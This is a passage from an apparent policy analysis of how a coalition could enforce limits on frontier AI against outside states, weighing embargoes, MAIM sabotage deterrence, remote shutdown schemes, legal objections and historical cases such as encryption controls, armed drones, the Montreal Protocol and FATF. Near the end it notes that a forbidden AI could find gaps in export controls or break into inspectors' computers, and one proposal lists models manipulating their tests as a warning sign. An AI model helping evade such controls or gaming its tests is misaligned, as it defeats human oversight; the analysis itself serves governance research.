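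Outsiders would do less harm to this scheme than to an embargo. Developers would often find it simpler to sell the tested model everywhere than to maintain a separate version, so outsiders would get safer products without contributing to the scheme or making its rules harder to enforce. Members also would not need to penalize other governments, which removes one cause of retaliation, although Washington might still object on behalf of American companies.

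The rules would reach only companies that want to sell in those markets. They would not affect a secret government project, and tests before release would not cover a dangerous model that a company used only internally. Members could cover internal models by making market access depend on everything a company develops, but this would cost developers more and so require a larger market. Tests might make it harder to get help with pathogen design from commercial AI services, but they would have no effect on open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

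LaForge and Orr want middle powers to agree on red lines for frontier AI in time for a summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency, but they give up little by endorsing it. Experience with military AI suggests that even this support can shrink. Middle powers started the REAIM series of summits on military AI. More than 50 states endorsed the first summit's document and more than 60 the second's, but RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that 40 had endorsed the third's.

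The third summit was also the first that neither the United States nor China endorsed. RSIS does not think this necessarily makes the summits irrelevant, and more states may have signed since. But signing did not require any state to give up trade, so fewer states would probably be willing to join an embargo against a superpower.

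## Sabotage and force against outsiders who can retaliate

An embargo takes time to hurt, and a violator close to success may finish first. If sanctions have a 10 percent chance of working each year, they have only about a 15 percent chance of stopping a project that will succeed in 18 months. They may never stop a government that values the forbidden capability more than anything it could lose in trade. Proposals for restraining AI therefore tend to keep sabotage and force as a last resort, as the MIRI agreement does with its protective actions.

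Force can also deter by making a violator expect to fail. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this deterrence by denial and distinguishes it from deterrence by punishment, which leaves a violator worse off even if it succeeds. In the deterrence condition, punishment adds to S, while denial lowers G because a project that somebody will probably wreck is less worth starting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had denial in mind when he wrote in Time in 2023 that countries observing a moratorium on frontier AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement.

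### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang give the best-known account of sabotage as deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. They argue that no superpower would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other powers would therefore want to wreck the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would have less reason to begin.

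The United States and China are the main pair, and each threatens the other. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. The response would escalate from covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centers and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing pressures that states will face anyway, not calling for attacks on AI facilities.

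MAIM assumes that states can observe and sabotage a rival's AI project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. It also says that most AI companies have weak security, so capable spies can learn what they are doing, and that fixing every vulnerability would slow a developer down. MAIM applies only to rational actors, so for terrorists *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on keeping chips and dangerous models out of their hands.

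MAIM needs no treaty, and it lets both rivals keep building AI until one of them comes close to the point that would trigger sabotage. A restraint coalition would use the same threat to make outsiders obey limits they never accepted, which is a more demanding goal.

### Objections and replies

AI development has no trigger as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that fully automated research is about the last stage at which anyone could still react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, recursive AI improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that red lines don't have to be precise. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could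 bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence that imprecise red lines deter attacks, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

A restraint coalition would have a clearer line to defend, since a limit on chips or training compute is easier to define than recursive self-improvement. MIRI recommends moving the red line back to such a limit. The coalition would still have to notice when somebody crossed it. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials because it relied heavily on better methods, which are harder to see than data centers. American analysts could also make the opposite mistake if they saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and concluded that it was racing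 to superintelligence.

MAIM's defenders hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Even a well-informed attack might achieve little. Stuxnet, the computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. After an attack, an AI developer can restart training from a saved copy. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

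Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. It could steer a rival away from the riskiest methods, make it spend money on protection instead of research, and provide some years in which to arrange verification. This is a reasonable answer for two rivals who want a delay, but a coalition that cannot accept a single success needs the delays to continue for as long as the ban does. If each attack sets a project back by eight months, the coalition has to attack at least every eight months. If the violator hardens its facilities so that each attack sets it back by only three months, the coalition has to attack at least four times a year.

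The target may also be able to deter the attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for a moment that neither can define. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that without MAIM's agreed steps, states would attack with less warning. Their answer is persuasive only if governments would attack even without MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that they would, because countries regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centers as outrageous.

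Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and make attacks harder by hiding, dispersing and hardening their facilities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience, partly because it would not hold back American technology. Such measures might reduce tension between two rivals, but they would make it harder for a coalition to use force later if either country left or refused to join.

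### More targets and more enforcers

Suppose each attack on a site independently has a 90 percent chance of success. The chance of destroying every site is 35 percent if there are 10 and 4 percent if there are 30. A violator training a frontier model needs most of its chips working together, so losing half of its sites might stop it. A group using a copied model to design a pathogen could carry on with one surviving machine. Its sites might also be ordinary offices or laboratories in a host state that knew nothing about them, and bombing a laboratory could release the pathogen.

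More enforcers make it harder to agree on what would trigger an attack. MAIM relies on talks to clarify red lines, and the number of pairs of powers that must reach an understanding rises from one with two powers to 45 with ten. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM works only if the key people already believe in it, and that somebody may always have missed the message. An outsider would also have to satisfy its most suspicious observer. If nine governments accepted its explanation for a new data center and a tenth did not, the tenth could still attack, and the outsider might retaliate against all ten. The outsider would therefore have less reason to open the site to inspectors.

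Retaliation is a particular problem for a coalition that forbids more capable AI, because a successful violator would have better AI than the enforcers. A patron could also lend its own advanced AI to the violator. As the violator's project advances, the evidence against it gets stronger, but an attack becomes less likely to work and the retaliation worse.

In this invented example, stopping a real violator averts a harm of 100, and the target retaliates whether it is guilty or not.

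| Stage of the project | Chance that the target is guilty | Chance that the attack works | Expected harm averted | Harm from retaliation | Is it worth attacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 80% | 32 | 30 | Yes |
| Middle | 60% | 60% | 36 | 40 | No |
| Late | 90% | 40% | 36 | 50 | No |

The attack is worthwhile only in the early stage, when the target is more likely to be innocent than guilty. A coalition that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would put the harm far above 100, so it would attack at any stage and on much weaker evidence.

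### Why other outsiders may hurry or hide

An attack can also lead other outsiders to hide their projects. Suppose a government could finish a forbidden project in three years at an open site or in five at a hidden one. It thinks an open site has a 5 percent chance per year of being destroyed, so building openly gives it an 86 percent chance of finishing. After another country loses a site, it raises its estimate to 40 percent a year, and its chance of finishing openly falls to 22 percent. If a hidden site still faces a risk of only 5 percent a year, hiding gives it a 77 percent chance.

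A government that has nearly finished its system may hurry instead, and could skip safety tests to reach the point where nobody dares to attack it.

Other outsiders may give up, but only if giving up looks safe. Libya abandoned its nuclear program in 2003. Eight years later, NATO air forces helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons.

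### Osirak and Iran

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq never got any plutonium from it. Historians disagree about how much the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb, because French technicians and international inspectors would have made it difficult to divert material secretly. Saddam Hussein then put far more money and people into a secret uranium enrichment program, which was much harder to monitor than the reactor. Inspectors discovered the program's full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, a war fought mainly over Kuwait.

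Force has sometimes worked better. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had been building in secret. Syria did not retaliate and, as far as anyone knows, did not rebuild it. Israel did not publicly admit the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to respond. The program was also vulnerable because it depended on a single large building and on help from North Korea.

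Iran had several sites and its own experts. It replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed and later installed many more. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, it kept enrichment below 4 percent until after the United States withdrew in 2018. After Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, was assassinated in November 2020, the Iranian parliament ordered the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent and restrict inspections. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel and within a week was enriching to 60 percent, much closer to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons.

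Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the delay could be up to two years. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent were. The attack destroyed equipment but also lowered p, the chance of detecting what Iran did next.

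The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, with aims that went beyond the nuclear program. Iran fired missiles at neighboring Gulf states and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, so countries that had taken no part in the attack also suffered. When the war began, more than 15 years after Stuxnet, Iran still had no nuclear weapon. Repeated sabotage may have contributed to that, along with sanctions, diplomacy and Iran's own hesitation.

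Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. A violator with advanced AI would probably be a harder target than Iran. A government has to replace bombed centrifuges, but it may still have a copy of its model after losing a data center. Iran also had no patron willing to fight for it and could not threaten the survival of the United States.

### Multi-sovereign deterrence

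A proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence extends MAIM to many states. An international body would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI in a few monitored sites and supervise development there. Frontier AI development anywhere else would be forbidden. The body could cut off rule-breakers from its models and chips, but would need broader support for harsher measures. A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off computing sites remotely. As a last resort, states with the military means could also attack a site on their own. Members would build the sites far from cities to limit deaths from an attack.

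Under these rules, a patron could not protect a violator with a veto, because other members could act without its consent. States could also stop the international body if somebody captured it. But giving more states the power to halt AI makes mistakes more likely.

Suppose there are 20 members. When the danger is real, each has only a 50 percent chance of wanting to halt the activity, because some miss the evidence and others protect a friend. In an ordinary false alarm, the chance is 10 percent. The last column assumes a false alarm in which all members have seen the same misleading intelligence, which raises the chance to 40 percent. In every case, the members then decide independently.

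| Members needed for a halt | Halt when the danger is real | Halt in an ordinary false alarm | Halt when everyone sees the same misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | Over 99.9% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 6 of 20 | 98% | 1% | 87% |
| 11 of 20 | 41% | Under 0.01% | 13% |

The 30 percent rule works very well if members make mistakes independently, but badly if they rely on the same satellite images or on one ally's intelligence service. A bloc with six votes could also abuse the rule by threatening to switch off a rival's computing sites unless the rival made concessions on trade or territory.

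A low voting threshold may be acceptable for a shutdown, since members could reverse a mistaken one within hours. But the proposal requires no vote for a missile strike, which is irreversible. A government would presumably want much better evidence before bombing a site than before voting to shut it down. Even so, if each of five capable states would wrongly attack in 1 percent of false alarms, at least one would attack in about 5 percent of them.

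The proposal argues that an attack on a data center need not lead to nuclear war, because Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But those strikes came during a war Russia had started, and they did not threaten a project Russia expected to make it dominant. A government might respond very differently to losing such a project.

Remote shutdown would also do little against outsiders, because it works only on chips with an off-switch that the owner has not disabled. A coalition facing an outsider with older chips would have to use sanctions, sabotage or bombing instead.

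### The legal objection

Members can agree in advance to off-switches and inspections, but an outsider has made no such agreement, so it breaks no promise to the coalition by training a forbidden model. Even if a member broke its promise, the others could lawfully respond only with measures short of force.

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. Many governments accept that a state may also defend itself against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept force against a danger that might arise later. Self-defense is hard to invoke against the training of an AI model, because training is not an attack and the developer may not intend one. Many governments would also treat cyber sabotage as force if it did as much damage as a bomb, and less damaging sabotage could still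 be unlawful interference.

Israel said it had destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in self-defense. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Israel, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had used force against a member that had accepted inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a proportionate defense. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. RAND researchers, however, have called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

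The Security Council could authorize force even against a state that had signed no agreement, but any permanent member could veto the authorization. Without it, some coalition members would probably refuse to provide bases or take part, which would lower f.

If the norm changed as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, outsiders could invoke it too. A restraint coalition would control most of the world's advanced chips, so a government that did not trust the coalition's promises could claim the same right to attack its data centers.

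## What happened to earlier coalitions as their technologies spread

Governments have mostly used export licenses, trade bans and blacklists to stop technologies from spreading, and have rarely resorted to bombing. Some of these restrictions are old enough to show what happens to enforcement as a technology gets cheaper.

This section compares four earlier arrangements: export controls on encryption, the missile regime that came to cover armed drones, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, and the international blacklist for money laundering. For each, it covers how many independent suppliers there were, how cheap copying became, how easily enforcers could see violations, what violators lost, and how long the arrangement worked. Only the ozone treaty closely fits the definition of a restraint coalition, because its members gave up the banned chemicals themselves. The governments that restricted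 encryption and missiles kept both and tried to stop others from getting them.

### Encryption export controls

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, nearly all its users were governments and armies, and the United States classified it as a munition. Exporters needed a separate license for each customer. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies limited sales to the Soviet bloc, also restricted encryption.

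Diffie and Landau (2000) judge in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that American controls prevented the widespread use of encryption for forty of the fifty years they were in force. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the policy's success. Few companies made encryption equipment in 1950, and the controls cost American firms little because they had few foreign customers.

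The US government lost control of knowledge about encryption long before it lost control of encryption products. In the 1970s IBM and several academics developed strong methods in public, and the National Security Agency (NSA) failed to get legal power over such research. But most people got encryption in American software and hardware, which were subject to export controls. Making a separate strong version for the home market was expensive, so companies often sold the weak export version everywhere. The controls therefore limited encryption for perhaps fifteen years after the methods became public.

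From 1992, American companies could get quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key. Diffie and Landau say that a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month in 1992. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, the same attack would have taken about 18 hours by 2000, so keys within the legal limit gave users less protection every year. A 128-bit key takes 2^88 times as much work to break as a 40-bit key, or roughly 3 × 10^26 times, yet strong encryption seemed to cost no more to build or run than weak encryption.

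Software made the limit hard to enforce. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called PGP with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it. Open-source software caused another problem because foreign programmers could add strong encryption to American programs exported without it.

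Foreign companies also began selling their own encryption products. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found 805 products from 35 countries, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption. An industry group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the survey, which counted products rather than sales. A government study had found in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets. But the controls helped some competitors. Brokat, a German company, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and within about four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software.

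By then a typical American computer company made more than half of its sales abroad, and the industry lobbied hard for change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government decided in 1996 to let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. In September 1999, with a bill to loosen the controls on its way to the House floor, the government announced that it would let companies export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a technical review. The new rules took effect in January 2000.

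The enforcers had also stopped agreeing. Koops (2005), in *Crypto Law Survey*, records that CoCom decided in 1991 to allow exports of mass-market encryption software, while the United States kept its stricter rules. In 1998 the United States persuaded CoCom's successor, the 33-member Wassenaar Arrangement, to set a 64-bit limit for mass-market products, but each member could decide how to apply it. Then reports about ECHELON, an American and British eavesdropping network, led many Europeans to suspect that the United States was spying on their companies and to conclude that weak encryption left them exposed to an ally. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on trade among its members and with close partners, and the United States relaxed its rules again the next month.

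The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration maintained in its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* that encryption export controls still worked, partly because most countries with advanced products shared American security concerns. But in the 2000 fiscal year the department denied only nine of 1,094 license applications. By then the government was mainly trying to review sales to foreign governments, armies and embargoed countries, a much easier task than keeping strong encryption from spreading.

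According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), open-weight AI models will be as hard to control as encryption software was. The comparison suits a ban on pathogen design better than a ban on developing more capable AI, because the encryption program PGP ran on a personal computer, while training a frontier model takes far more computing power.

Governments could also tolerate losing the fight over encryption. It protects banks and shops as well as criminals, and in 1996 an expert panel convened at Congress's request concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. A coalition that expected a catastrophe would presumably have resisted the industry for longer.

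### The missile regime and armed drones

The United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. It now has 35 members, which follow voluntary guidelines meant to keep nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from reaching their targets by missile. Members should nearly always refuse to export any missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. The rule predates armed drones, but it covers large ones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper.

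According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States has exported drones in the restricted class to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all members of the regime. Other buyers went elsewhere, and Fortune's *These countries have armed drones* (2016) named China and Israel as exporters outside the regime. China promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines without joining, but press and expert reports say it has exported drones in the restricted class.

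Drone Wars UK, a British organization that monitors the use of armed drones, has tracked the spread of large, reusable ones. Its count excludes the small, single-use attack drones common in Ukraine. Its *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) reports that 22 states gained armed drones between 2013 and 2021. Nine of the 11 that did so by 2018 bought them from China. Of the 11 that followed, three bought from China and six from Turkey. Six more countries acquired military drones in 2022, all of the drones made in Turkey, according to CNAS (2024). Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) reports that 48 states operated armed drones by March 2025, and that 23 of them had got their first ones from Turkey.

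Turkey, however, has been a member of the missile regime since 1997. Its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kilograms, less than a third of the 500-kilogram payload that triggers the regime's strictest rule. The members chose that threshold with nuclear warheads in mind, but engineers later found that a much lighter load of guided bombs made a useful weapon. A limit on training compute could fail in the same way if better methods made smaller runs dangerous.

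Most buyers could not have built these aircraft themselves. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2025) reports that Indonesia worked on its own armed drone for at least seven years before canceling it in 2022. It already had six Chinese drones and later agreed to buy Turkish ones. Some early purchases were disappointing. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale, and Iraq reportedly had only one in working order by 2019. But a few suppliers were enough to undo the restraint of all the others. Ethiopia reportedly used Chinese, Turkish and Iranian drones in the same war.

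Canada controlled one important part of many Turkish TB2 drones, the camera system. It suspended exports of the cameras to Turkey in 2020, after Azerbaijan used the drones against Armenian forces, and canceled the permits the following year. Turkey switched to a Turkish camera and kept selling the drones.

The United States then loosened its own rules. In 2018 it proposed that the regime treat some slower drones as less sensitive. The members did not agree, so in July 2020 the United States applied the change alone, to drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometers an hour. American arms manufacturers had lobbied for this change for years (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). The Biden administration kept the policy and, in January 2025, issued guidance that allowed more flexibility in individual cases (Wilson and Swope, 2025, *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*).

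In September 2025 the State Department went further and began to review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. Washington had not managed to stop its competitors from selling drones, so it decided to compete. An official told Reuters that the aim was for American companies to lead the drone market, which Turkey and China would otherwise take over. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a report that the change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s.

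CNAS blames American restraint for the rise of Chinese and Turkish competitors. That restraint probably helped them, but Turkey also wanted drones for its own war against Kurdish militants. Turkey's TB2 reportedly costs around $5 million, compared with roughly $30 million for an American Reaper, so it would have attracted buyers even if Washington had approved every sale.

The spread of armed drones is also a slightly unfair test of a regime designed to stop missiles carrying weapons of mass destruction. The Congressional Research Service says many people consider the regime's standards effective. Argentina, for example, abandoned its Condor II ballistic missile in the early 1990s under American pressure. RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 played down the danger that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles, so relaxing the drone rules may have seemed a small concession. Vann Van Diepen,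 a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that this concession could become a precedent for relaxing the rules on missiles too. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls for more radical reform and treats selling American missiles and drones to selected countries as part of the solution.

### The Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut and later to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, but only in CFCs and products containing them, whereas the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club would apply to all of a non-member's goods.

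| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 1989 | The treaty enters into force |
| January 1990 | Members stop importing CFCs from non-members |
| June 1990 | Members agree to set up a fund for developing countries |
| June 1991 | China joins |
| February 1992 | South Korea joins |
| June 1992 | India joins |
| January 1993 | Members stop exporting CFCs to non-members |
| May 1993 | Members stop importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other listed products containing CFCs from non-members |

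By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Scott Barrett's model predicts that treaties like this attract few members. In his book *Environment and Statecraft*, he attributes much of the protocol's success to its restrictions on trade with non-members. Members rarely had to use these restrictions, because countries joined rather than lose the trade.

The treaty's design helped. It could take effect only after countries accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so non-members faced a large bloc from the start. By comparison, the middle-power treaty on superintelligence would start with 20 percent of the world economy. Members could also exempt a non-member that obeyed the limits, so a government could avoid the penalty without joining.

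A rival explanation is that giving up CFCs was cheap and rich countries paid for much of it. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, or about $3.6 trillion if others joined. Most of the benefits would come from preventing deaths from skin cancer. On these figures, the United States needed no threat to comply. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the substitutes.

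Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to help with their costs. Rich countries promised the fund $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both governments had made clear that they wanted money and technology in return for joining, and they joined after the fund was agreed.

The dates fit either explanation, since all three countries in the table joined after the promise of money but before the harshest trade restrictions. South Korea is the best evidence that the restrictions mattered, because it exported many cars and appliances to members and has not drawn on the fund. China and India probably joined mainly because of payments and cheap substitutes, which left only a small cost for the threat to their trade to outweigh. Under a ban on superintelligence, governments would have to give up something that may have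 no substitute at any price.

Violations still occurred, and some took years to find. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were declaring almost no production. The following year, researchers using measurements from South Korea and Japan traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell.

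Foreign scientists could measure the emissions in the air without anyone's permission, whereas a secret training run leaves no such trace. Even with airborne evidence, detection took about six years, and the measurements identified a region rather than the factories responsible. The delay was tolerable because the ozone layer takes decades to recover and a few years of extra emissions do limited harm.

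The members were also lenient with Russia, a large violator that was short of money, when it missed its 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. Other countries put some limits on its exports but paid to close its factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and, since 2001, the financing of terrorism. Experts from other countries evaluate each government's laws and how well it enforces them. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on its grey list, and asks governments to protect their financial systems from the few on its black list, which in 2025 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

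FATF cannot fine anyone, but its lists have an effect because banks use them to judge risk. A bank may ask customers from a listed country for more documents, charge them more or refuse their business. Unlike export controls, this spreads the burden of enforcement, because if more countries have lax rules, thousands of banks do the extra checking at their own expense.

In a 2019 article and her later book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse found that countries listed by FATF were more likely to adopt laws against terrorist financing that met its standard. The effect was stronger in countries more dependent on international markets. Thailand, one of her cases, passed new laws in early 2013, about a year after FATF moved it to a more serious list. FATF removed Thailand from its lists that June.

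The size of the financial penalty is less certain. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. An earlier study by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no clear effect of the blacklist on international bank flows. Listed countries often have other problems that worry investors, so the effect of listing is hard to isolate. But the threat of listing may work even if the average loss is small, because a finance minister can't know in advance how banks will react.

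Passing laws is also easier than stopping crime. In 2022 FATF reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that far fewer used them effectively. Ronald Pol, who studies money laundering, estimated in 2020 that the whole system intercepts less than 0.1 percent of criminal money. A restraint coalition that copied FATF could end up with AI laws in nearly every country but few inspections of data centers.

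FATF has had the least success against large states. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF did not list it. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist the country despite repeated Ukrainian requests. Banks have good reason to avoid a small country on the list, but they could hardly avoid the United States, since they need dollars.

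### Wagman's proposal for AI

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired FATF's risk group, wants governments to apply similar methods to AI. Wagman (2026) argues in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control, because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world. Governments would first agree on the main risks and on criteria for judging results. Panels of government and industry experts would then assess states and companies. Those that met the criteria would get market access and cooperation, and the others would face rising costs.

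Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) proposes that the two leading powers agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, they would slow or stop specified development work. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect and damaging enough to the cheater that both governments would rather comply.

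A list like FATF's could be useful against host states. If a country let anyone run unregistered chips, chip suppliers, cloud companies and insurers could treat all its data centers as risky, much as banks treat accounts from a grey-listed country. Banks take FATF's lists seriously partly because American regulators have fined some banks billions of dollars, and these companies would need to fear similar penalties. For a ban on pathogen design, governments could list countries whose companies sell synthetic DNA without checking the customer or the order.

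FATF's method is much less promising for the problem in Wagman's second article, where the two largest states would have to restrain themselves. FATF has never imposed serious consequences on a large state. Wagman says that an understanding between the two is essential but that only a broader coalition, such as the G20, could make restraint last. The order matters because a list backed by both governments would seriously threaten almost every other country, while a list that either of them opposed would leave many countries with another supplier. FATF may also be worth having even if it misses most laundered money, but a coalition that cannot tolerate a single successful evasion would have to be far more effective.

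### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Independent suppliers | Cost of copying or evasion | Visibility of violations | Penalty | How long it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption controls | Few at first, then companies in at least 35 other countries by 1999 | Almost nothing once software circulated | Low for downloads, higher for commercial sales | Prosecution of exporters at home, nothing for foreign makers | About 40 years |
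| Missile regime, for armed drones | The United States and Israel at first, at least five exporting countries by 2025 | High to develop, moderate to buy | High, since buyers display and use them | Little for rival exporters | About 12 years, from the first American strikes in 2001 to the spread of Chinese exports |
| Montreal Protocol | A limited number of chemical companies | Low, but substitutes were cheap too | Good for large emissions, after a delay | Loss of trade in CFCs and related products | Since 1989 |
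| FATF | Any country with lax rules | Low | Good for laws, poor for laundering | Costlier banking and possibly less investment | Since about 2000 for laws, with little measured effect on crime |

*The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) lists five drone exporters: Turkey, China, the United States, Iran and Israel.

The controls on encryption and armed drones both depended on suppliers refusing to sell, and both weakened when buyers found other suppliers. The Montreal Protocol and FATF instead penalized countries that stayed outside the rules, and let them end the penalties by complying. Knowing who the suppliers were did not decide the outcome, since everyone could see who was selling armed drones and the sales continued because the sellers lost little by them.

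Four selected cases cannot establish a general rule, so they don't show that a restraint coalition should copy the last two. The table has almost as many explanations as cases, and several of those factors changed together. The two arrangements that lasted had penalties for outsiders, but they also required less of governments. Replacing a refrigerant or passing a banking law is a far smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a technology that could make it dominant. Both arrangements also started when the United States and Europe controlled a larger share of world trade and finance than they do now, so they provide little evidence about a multipolar world.

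AI also differs from all four in that it could work out how to defeat a control system. Encryption can hide a smuggler's messages and a drone can attack a border post, but neither can do this. A government or group that violated a ban on advanced AI could use the forbidden system to find gaps in export controls, design substitutes for parts it couldn't buy, or break into the inspectors' computers. The violator would get better at evading enforcement as its project succeeded, whereas making CFCs gave producers no such advantage.

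## What could keep enforcement feasible for decades

A ban may have to outlast the advantages that its enforcers start with, including their economic weight. Suppose that a restraint coalition produces 70 percent of the world's output and grows at 3 percent a year, while everyone else grows at 5 percent. After t years, the coalition's share is

0.7 × 1.03^t / (0.7 × 1.03^t + 0.3 × 1.05^t)

which falls to half after about 44 years and to 47 percent after 50.

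| Outsiders' growth, if members grow at 3% | Coalition's share after 20 years | Coalition's share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 66% | 59% |
| 5% | 61% | 47% |
| 8% | 47% | 18% |

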